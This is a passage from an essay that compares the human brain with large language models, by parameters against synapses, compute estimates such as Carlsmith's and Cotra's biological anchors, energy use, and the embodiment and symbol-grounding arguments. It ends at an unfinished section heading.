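Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, objected to LeCun that a synapse and the branching cells it connects are much more complicated than a single parameter. The best-known evidence for this is "Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks" (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of one cell from a rat's cortex would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict this well. When the researchers removed one kind of receptor from the simulated cell, a single hidden layer was enough.

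The need for a deep network to imitate one neuron suggests that a neuron does more computing than an artificial unit, but it is weaker evidence that the brain's parameter count should be multiplied by the size of that network. The network's size measures how hard the cell's behavior is to copy, not how much the cell has learned. A neural network would also need many parameters to imitate a pocket calculator, which has learned nothing. Cells of one type share much of their chemistry and general shape. Experience mainly changes the strength and arrangement of their synapses, which the synapse count already covers, if crudely.

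Another difference favors the models. A synapse handles only the signals that arrive at its one location, but a program can use the same parameter in many places. For example, a network can detect vertical edges in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by sliding one filter of nine parameters across all 50,176 positions. The same job would take about 450,000 connections if each position had its own set, as in the eye and brain.

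Language models similarly pass every token on a page through the same layers, so they need to store information about commas only once. GLM-5.4, a November 2026 model described in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, goes further and runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for every token. The brain also reuses its synapses, for instance when a person hears one word after another, but it has no known way to copy one synapse's learned strength to a million others.

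Much of the brain also does work that a language model doesn't have to do. Commenters on Language Log pointed out that the brain of LeCun's cat has to control its muscles, see, hear and keep its heart beating. Liberman replied that LeCun was talking about deep networks in general, which engineers have long used for images and sound and increasingly use for robots. That is a fair defense of LeCun's broader view, but his numerical comparison is still flawed because he took the parameter counts from language models.

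Nobody knows what share of a person's synapses supports the abilities on which people are compared with language models. If it were a tenth of those in the neocortex, a model would need 15 trillion parameters to match their number, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have almost a fifth of that.

These uncertainties multiply. If each synapse is equivalent to ten parameters, a model would need 1,500 trillion parameters to match the neocortex, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 0.2% of that. If each parameter is equivalent to ten synapses and only a tenth of the neocortex is relevant, 1.5 trillion would be enough, and the model already has nearly twice as many. Both sets of assumptions are consistent with current knowledge. The claim that models are far behind because they have 1% of the brain's connections depends entirely on how many parameters are equivalent to a synapse, which nobody has measured.

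### Whether more connections mean more intelligence

Even if we knew how many parameters correspond to one synapse, a count would predict intelligence only if intelligence rose with the count. Other animals let us test whether it does. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. Elephants are clever, but no existing test shows them to be three times as intelligent as people.

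The usual reply is that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a person's. Gorillas and orangutans have about half as many cortical neurons as people. Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in the cortex is the best predictor of a species' cognitive abilities, and on that measure people rank above elephants and the other apes.

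Whales may have far fewer cortical neurons than earlier studies estimated. Those studies, which counted cells in samples of sliced tissue, gave the minke whale about 13 billion and the pilot whale more than 37 billion, over twice the human figure. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues dissolved the right half of one whale's brain, including 148 separate blocks of cortex. They got a total of 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier figure, and concluded that the older method had grossly overestimated the number in whales. Their group's earlier work predicts only about 3 billion for the pilot whale.

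The new count was thorough, but it covered only half of one brain, and Herculano-Houzel, whose theory it supports, took part in it. The pilot whale remains a possible counterexample until somebody counts its neurons by both methods. Researchers also lack a good way to compare a whale's intelligence with an ape's.

Even if she is right about the cortex, her claim doesn't support comparing a brain with a language model by counting connections. It would mean that 251 billion neurons arranged as an elephant's cerebellum add less to general intelligence than 16 billion arranged as a human cortex, so the arrangement matters more than the number. More neurons do seem to bring more ability among brains with a similar design, such as those of primates. Scaling laws also compare networks of one design, trained in similar ways. Neither pattern is a reason to expect a brain and a Transformer with equal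 counts to be equally intelligent.

The human cerebellum is another test, since it contains about 80% of a person's neurons. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China born without a cerebellum. She had learned to speak and walk several years late and was unsteady on her feet, but her mental impairment was slight. This is strong evidence against using neuron count as the measure, but weaker evidence against using synapse count, because the cerebellum probably has only a few percent of the brain's synapses.

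People who have lost much of the cortex are a better test for synapses. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had this operation as children. Their language was intact, and the remaining half contained the same brain networks that other people have. Many patients do much worse, often because of the disease that led to the operation. Still, if the usual figures apply, these six adults managed with around 75 trillion synapses in the neocortex.

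In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues reported a more famous case, a 44-year-old French civil servant whose skull was largely filled with fluid. He was married with two children and had an IQ of 75. His case is less informative because fluid can compress brain tissue as well as replace it, and nobody counted his neurons.

These cases refute the idea of a threshold at 100 trillion synapses, but they don't show that the number of synapses is irrelevant. In the Chinchilla formula, halving a network's parameters raises the error due to its limited size by only about a quarter. If ability depended on brain size in a similarly smooth way, a person could lose half the cortex and keep most abilities.

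Healthy people also vary widely in neuron count, and their brain volume only weakly predicts their intelligence. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review of cell counts, reports that in each of three studies some individuals had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence across more than 8,000 people, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in intelligence.

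The number of synapses falls as a child grows up, while ability increases. Peter Huttenlocher found in *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* that the density of synapses peaks at the age of one or two, at about 50% above the adult average, and falls until about 16. A toddler's brain is somewhat smaller than an adult's, but not small enough to offset its higher density. The older child has gained experience, and that experience has pruned the network.

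Language models show the same thing more clearly, because developers can improve a model without changing its size. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning. The score on the company's own test of long programming tasks rose from 56% to 61%, while the number of parameters stayed at 2.8 trillion. An earlier model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters.

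### What a connection count can support

The brain proves that a network with roughly 150 trillion synapses can be enough for general intelligence. People may need other things in order to think, but they don't need a quadrillion synapses in the neocortex, and the adults with half a cerebrum suggest that 75 trillion can be enough. This is evidence against the view that intelligence requires an unimaginably large machine. A company can already store a network of 150 trillion parameters, which would take up about 75 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

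The proof applies to networks with the brain's wiring, its way of learning and a childhood spent in a body. It doesn't extend to a Transformer of the same size trained on text. It therefore gives the scaling hypothesis only limited support, since sceptics such as LeCun also believe that a large enough network of the right design would be intelligent. It also doesn't establish a minimum size for such a network. The brain evolved under the constraints of living cells and a power supply of about 20 watts, and there is no reason to think it is the smallest network that would work.

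A date for matching the brain is even harder to justify, because it depends heavily on the assumptions. Moonshot's largest model grew from 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters in about a year. If the company kept up that pace from July 2026, it would reach 150 trillion around the middle of 2030. If each synapse is worth ten parameters, the date moves to late 2032. If 1.5 trillion parameters are enough, DeepSeek V4-Pro passed the mark in April 2026, with no notable change that month.

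## Comparing the brain's computation with training and running a model

A count of connections leaves out how often the brain uses them. A synapse may carry a signal once a second or less, while a chip can use the same parameter thousands of times a second. Some forecasters therefore compare operations. They estimate how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to match a brain, and how many it would need in total to learn what a person learns. Because operations have a market price, forecasters can use such an estimate to predict when that much computing will be affordable.

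### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood fairly well what it computes. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, notes that its million output fibers report edges and movements about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

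1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

That last step is the weakest. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate that started from the same 10⁹ but reached only 10¹³, because he scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size. Both estimates assume that the rest of the brain works like the retina.

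Moravec's hardware forecasts were good, if a little cautious. In *Mind Children* (1988) he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and a $10,000 computer to do so by 2020 or 2030. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, and Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2017 for about $10,000, was ten times faster still. But scientists used the Earth Simulator to model the climate, and nobody could have programmed it to hold a conversation. Moravec later gave a later date for human-level intelligence than for the hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he expected cheap hardware of the right speed in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines to start rivaling human intelligence only by 2050.

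### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a more careful estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

He relied most on estimating the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

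Another method generalizes Moravec's, scaling up from the retina or the visual cortex. Carlsmith gave it less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does, and the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also used physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. He only sketched the remaining method, which works from how much information the brain's parts exchange.

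Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These estimates assume enough memory and the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. One researcher who simulated a brain couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every time step. Carlsmith also warned that the experts he consulted may have leaned toward low estimates.

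Today's models use less computation than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token, or about 208 billion operations. At 50 tokens a second it needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of that estimate and the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Even if the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that takes a person an hour, it performs about 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3.6 × 10¹⁸ for a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For the tasks that such a model can do, it probably uses fewer operations than a person's brain.

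### A lifetime of computation

The comparison with training uses the brain's total computation. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. If people can learn everything they know with that much computation, perhaps a machine can too. The figure for PaLM, a Google model, comes from Epoch AI, and the last row comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

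| Model | Training operations | Brain lifetimes, at 10²⁴ each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Largest runs by early 2026 | probably over 10²⁶ | over 100 |

Nothing special happened when the computation used to train models passed what a human brain does in a lifetime, partly because nobody knows how much that is. Carlsmith's full range implies 10²² to 10²⁶ operations per lifetime. Training GPT-3 took about 30 lifetimes' worth of operations by the lowest estimate, while training GPT-4 took a fifth of a lifetime's worth by the highest.

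A better measurement wouldn't have settled the matter either, because the lifetime figure is what the brain's own way of learning needs, in a brain that evolution had already laid out. A developer who knew that method might need only 10²⁴ operations, but a different method may need a thousand times as many, or may never match people at all. Still, the comparison makes it harder to argue that models fall short of people merely because they have used too little computation.

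The total also doesn't show how long the computation would take. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could get through 10²⁴ operations in under three hours if its owner could divide the work among them. Developers of language models can do this because the chips process different texts at once and combine the resulting corrections to the model. *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* considers a worst case in which a brain-like learner can't merge what several copies have learned. Such a learner would have to go through its experiences one after another, however many chips its developer owned.

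### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, used his work in the best-known forecast of this kind. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computation needed for training from six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary and assume the training methods of 2020.

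| Anchor | Median training operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% was for the possibility that all six were far too low.

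Her lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple figure of 10²⁴. One reason is that human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Another is that a lower figure would have implied that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft, had a substantial chance of being transformative.

For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, with nervous systems like a nematode worm's. At about 10⁴ FLOP/s each, they would have performed 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds. People sometimes treat this as an upper limit, but *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

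The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight, and they use a formula:

training operations = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in a second, for example three or four words of text. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. KPᵅ is the number of training examples a network of that size needs, with K and α estimated from machine-learning theory and experiments. H, the horizon, is how many subjective seconds of work it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It may be about a second for writing grammatical English and years for running a company.

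With 10¹³ examples, training requires 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations if the horizon is one second, and 10³⁵ if it is a million seconds, or 12 days. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

To convert operations into dates, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. These assumptions gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

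### How the forecast has held up

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, and gave a 15% chance by 2030. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. In January 2026 she published predictions for the year, and by March she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering predictions already looked much too conservative.

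AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the 2020 forecast hasn't strictly failed. But the blogger Scott Alexander checked its assumptions about growth in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Cotra had expected effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold. The medium-horizon anchor requires 10¹¹ times as much effective compute as GPT-3. Starting from 2020, developers would reach it in 2040 at the slower rate and in 2031 at the faster rate. Cotra's own dates were later because she expected growth to slow down.

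Cotra was close on spending and on the price of chips. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year but which improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months. She assumed a halving time of two or three years instead, because she expected progress toward transformative AI to be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. Over six years, methods become 5 times as efficient if the compute needed halves every two and a half years, and 23 times as efficient if it halves every 16 months. If efficiency triples each year, as it roughly did, they become 729 times as efficient. Cotra had written that she spent less time on the algorithm estimate than on any other main part of the model.

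Alexander concludes that the model was nearly right apart from this number. He points out that a later version by Davidson, with corrected growth rates, gives AGI in 2030. His conclusion overrates the anchors, because 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe but hasn't yet been tested by events. Observers can measure how fast compute and efficiency grow, but they can't check whether 10³² or 10³⁷ operations is the right target until somebody builds AGI.

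### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in 2021. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He argued that forecasters can graph only the first, and that biology adds a single data point about what evolution needed, when evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's.

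Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought brains and chips would use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts they use seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either one uses it.

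Even so, he was confident that a well-designed mind would need fewer operations than a brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in a fraction of a second can involve only about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A fast machine that works step by step can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true, so chips should need far fewer operations than neurons for some tasks.

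Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the figures were better read as a soft upper bound. He argued that by the time a developer can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. New methods would then make Cotra's dates too late but not useless. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of strong AI between 2010 and 2020, which he thought looked good compared with most people's assumption that strong AI was nowhere close.

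Karnofsky said he would take an energy comparison seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if insect-like abilities had appeared at insect-like levels of power, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation was the better measure. This is a fair reply, because scaling laws connect computation to performance, and nothing similar connects power to performance once chips become more efficient.

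The bound holds only if the brute-force route works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it did. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off, doing about as well as GPT-4 would "but not much better".

A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligent designs in different ways, so a forecaster has to show that the computation one search needs is evidence of how much the other needs. Another commenter replied that the searches are connected, because researchers know about brains and have partly copied them. That connection is real but loose, since neurons inspired neural networks but children don't learn by predicting trillions of tokens.

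### Testing both sides against the gains in efficiency

Yudkowsky proposed a test of the claim that better algorithms only halve the compute needed every two or three years. If that were true, he said, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2 with the methods of 2017, before the Transformer, using about twice the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that in very small training runs, all the improvements it tested made training only about 8 times as efficient as with the older LSTM design. But it extrapolated that in a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer would by itself make training 352 times as efficient.

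GPT-2 was smaller than that, so the factor would have been lower, but probably not anywhere near two. The switch also accounts for 72% of the total measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a steady halving time poorly describes progress that depends so much on one invention.

Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting what would come next. No comparable change of design has replaced the Transformer since 2020, and models have gone far beyond GPT-4. But he was talking about the exact GPT design, which developers have since changed. One change is to use only part of the network for each token, which he had mentioned as a possible improvement but doubted would lead anywhere. These changes are refinements, though, and his argument for ignoring the anchors relied on larger surprises. Alexander credits him with a better point, that 2050 was too late either way,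 because if deep learning took that long to pay off, somebody would find a faster method first.

Gains in efficiency also make it hard to tell which anchors developers have already passed. Cotra's targets assume 2020 methods, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is equivalent to a larger run using 2020 methods. How much larger depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of that rate from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

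| Gain in efficiency per year | A 2026 run of 10²⁶ operations, in 2020 terms | Anchors passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ | Lifetime |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ | Lifetime |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10³⁶ | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

The 60-fold estimate is disputed, but other evidence doesn't narrow the range much. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues compared individual models directly and got gains of between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, but they considered the method quite unreliable.

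If the 60-fold rate is right, developers have passed the anchors to which Cotra gave 60% of her weight without producing transformative AI, which would suggest that her requirements were too low or that compute wasn't the main obstacle. At the lower rates, they have passed only the anchor she gave 5%, which doesn't count against her forecast. Karnofsky's soft upper bound is consistent with both cases, since it allows for decades more. Yudkowsky's complaint also applies in both, because forecasters still can't measure the number they most need.

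### Twenty watts

Over 10⁹ seconds, a brain running on 20 watts uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly half of what an average American home uses in a year. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of H100 time to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. At the chips' rated 700 watts, that is 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, about 3,900 times the brain's total. The run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 38 times as many as the brain performs in 10⁹ seconds at Carlsmith's central figure, so each operation used about 100 times as much energy as one in the brain.

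That factor of 100 is only as reliable as the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If 10¹³ is enough to match a brain, Meta's chips used about the same energy per operation as the brain does. If it takes 10¹⁷, the brain is 10,000 times as efficient. The ratio of 3,900 for the total energy doesn't depend on that estimate, though the model learned a great deal that no single person knows.

Running a finished model uses much less energy than training one. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to power a brain for 43 seconds. Most people would need longer than that to write a page on an unfamiliar subject. The figure doesn't include training, and an agent that works for hours uses far more.

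The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible on 20 watts, so engineers have a lot of room to improve how machines learn. That doesn't mean a machine has to be that efficient to be intelligent. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 70 megawatts for the chips alone, as much as 3.5 million brains, and companies have been willing to pay for it. The cost of electricity limits how many copies of a model a company can run and how often it can train a new one, but not how capable a single model can be.

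## The argument that intelligence needs a body

Counts of synapses, operations and watts leave out the body. Every human brain has spent its life moving one, and some philosophers and roboticists think no machine could become intelligent without doing something similar. Views that connect intelligence to having a body are called embodied cognition. The strongest version holds that the body is part of thinking itself. Weaker versions hold that a learner needs a body to acquire concepts, or only that having one helps.

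### What a body is supposed to contribute

The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that people perceive the world through what their bodies can do in it. For example, a blind man practiced with a cane feels the curb at its tip and doesn't notice the handle in his palm. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch built a theory of the mind on this idea in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). In their view, cognition is the activity of a creature that senses and acts, so the body is part of thinking. They rejected the view that the mind makes an inner copy of a ready-made world.

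The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand abstract concepts through physical experience. For example, English speakers say that prices rise because they have seen piles get higher as people add to them.

Hubert Dreyfus brought Merleau-Ponty's ideas into the debate about AI with *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He criticized programs that follow written rules because he thought skilled people don't work that way. Neural networks don't follow written rules either, so much of his case doesn't apply to LLMs. But in 1988 he and his brother Stuart argued that a network would generalize as people do only if it had a humanlike body, needs and emotions.

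The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that engineers should start with bodies. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move about and survive, and very little time to get from there to language and reasoning. He concluded that reasoning would be fairly simple once machines could cope with the physical world. His group at MIT built simple robots that had no detailed inner map of their surroundings, including one that wandered around the offices collecting empty soda cans. Developers of LLMs started with language instead, and their systems were proving famous theorems before any robot could clear a table as well as a child.

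Only the claim that a learner needs a body to acquire concepts would count against scaling an LLM, because it implies failures that more text and compute won't fix. If a body merely helps, developers may need more data to train a model without one, but that only makes training more expensive. It is less clear whether the claim that a body is part of thinking counts against scaling, because it doesn't imply any particular failure. Someone who holds it can accept that a model does everything its developers report and still deny that it is thinking. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so a machine could meet them without thinking in that sense.

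Even the claim about concepts does not specify what counts as a body. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), a set of interviews with neuroscientists, Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London says that part of him believes humanlike intelligence needs a physical body, but that goals and a realistic digital world might do instead. A coding agent already acts in a digital world when it runs a program, sees the error message and tries something else. If that is enough, current training methods already provide a body of sorts. Others, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, put more weight on how a body senses its own internal state than on how it moves.

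### The grounding argument

The best-developed argument that text isn't enough concerns the meaning of words. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model trained only on text learns only how words relate to other words.
2. What a word means depends on its connection to things outside language.
3. Relations among words can't supply that connection.
4. So the model's words have no meaning of their own.
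5. A system whose words have no meaning of their own can't be generally intelligent.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), supported the third premise with a thought experiment in which someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown words. Learning this way would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have done similar things by using what they know of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

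He was criticizing the rule-based AI of the time, and he thought neural networks could be part of the solution. A network could learn to recognize horses and stripes through a camera, and the system could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Only the basic words need a direct link to the senses, and there may be few of them. In "The Latent Structure of Dictionaries" (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues calculated that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others.

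Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the things they describe. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. The octopus manages small talk well, but Bender and Koller thought it would fail when the islander wanted help with a catapult for throwing coconuts, because it has no idea what a coconut is.

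This prediction has failed for language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) already noted that LLMs often gave plausible answers to questions of this kind. Those answers show that a large enough body of text contains much of what the octopus lacked. The octopus might still have failed, since it had only two people's messages to learn from, while LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about catapults. In the paper's version of the story, the islanders may never notice the substitution, and the only question is whether the octopus's messages mean anything. No test of behavior could refute that version, but it also gives no reason to expect a model to fail at anything.

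### How a model's words could refer to things

Relations among words carry a surprising amount of information about the world. "Red" and "orange" appear in similar sentences partly because the colors look similar. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 the names of some colors with their numerical codes, and it could then roughly work out the codes of other colors from their names. It could also learn directions such as left and north in small grids made of text characters, even after the researchers rotated the grids. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe research in which models trained only on text and models trained only on images arranged their concepts in similar ways, and the similarity increased with the size of the models.

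They still don't think structure alone can connect words to the world, because one structure can fit many things. Anyone with a table of the straight-line distances between a hundred unnamed towns could draw an accurate map of them. But the table wouldn't show which way is north, whether the map is a mirror image, or which country the towns are in.

Their own answer is that models get the missing connection from people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their words trace back, through teachers and books, to someone who has handled it. An LLM's words are connected to uranium in the same way, through its training text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that if models' words refer to anything, it is because human speakers have left traces of the world in language.

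Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a system must be able to be wrong about the world, not only about the next word. A network that correctly predicts a false sentence has done what pretraining rewards. When people then rate its answers for truthfulness and a developer trains it on the ratings, a false answer counts as an error. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the ratings are an imperfect guide to the facts. Automatic checks on programs and proofs are stricter, and developers now use them much more.

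Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images or a body are necessary or sufficient for words to refer to things. On their view, adding a camera would not be enough to answer Harnad, though it looks like the most direct reply. They imagine a network trained on complete recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would have far more information about the world than an LLM, but it too would only predict the next piece of a recording. If that cuts an LLM off from the world, it also cuts off this network.

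Their defense covers less than it seems to, because they don't claim that reference gives a model understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why reference matters if it doesn't. It matters little to the dispute about scaling. A model whose word "uranium" refers to uranium may still be bad at chemistry, and nobody has shown that a model whose words referred to nothing would have to be. Critics of scaling need a link of this kind between reference and ability, which is the fifth premise and the one philosophers have done the least to defend. Studying learners who have missed some bodily experience is a better way to test whether concepts require it.

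### Kittens, sentences and people born without arms

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with ten pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day in the light on a kind of carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other in a small basket, so both saw much the same thing. Afterwards the walkers avoided an apparent drop every time, while the passengers stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow one. The passengers also failed to put out their paws when lowered toward a table. After two days of moving freely in the light, the passengers behaved normally.

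So watching wasn't enough for the kittens to learn to guide their movements by sight. The experiment didn't test more abstract concepts, though, and the kittens that had ridden for weeks caught up after two days of practice. V-JEPA 2 similarly learned mostly by watching video, then needed only a little robot footage to learn what actions do.

A well-known experiment seemed to show that the body helps people understand language. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak (2002) asked 35 people to judge whether sentences made sense by moving a hand toward or away from themselves. "Art handed you the pen," for example, describes a movement toward the reader. People answered 155 milliseconds faster, about 9% of the usual response time, when their hand moved in the same direction as the action in the sentence. This suggested that they were simulating the action as they read about it.

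The finding did not hold up in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, in which Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), including Glenberg, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect among the 1,278 participants in the analysis. For native English speakers, the average effect was within about half a percent of zero. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers in the field, objects that the task was complicated and that the results had two peaks, one on either side of zero. But the theory predicts that matching movements make people faster, and results in which some people speed up and others slow down don't confirm that. Morey and colleagues point out that other evidence, such as brain scans that show motor activity during reading,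 is unaffected. Those scans don't show whether the activity is needed for understanding or just accompanies it.

People born without arms provide a more direct test of whether understanding an action requires simulating it with one's own motor system. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) studied a small group of people whose arms were missing or very short from birth, so they couldn't simulate ordinary arm movements from experience. In eight experiments, the participants recognized, predicted and remembered other people's arm and hand actions about as quickly and accurately as people with typical arms, with some variation between individuals. They also showed a typical bias, seeing a moving arm as slightly further along than it was, but only if the position ahead would be comfortable. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign that viewers use their own motor system.

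People blind from birth know a good deal about how things look. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarizes research in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables, but the participants didn't use color to sort the fruits into groups. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* likewise found that the two groups share most of their knowledge and differ in the details, most of all about animals. So language can convey the main facts about appearance, but it leaves out some details that people learn by sight.

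These results make it unlikely that concepts depend on any one sense or limb, but they don't show that a learner could do without all of them. Blind people can still touch a banana, and people without arms can still walk around. No one has ever grown up without a body, so LLMs are a better test than any person of whether a learner needs one.

### Which human concepts models recover

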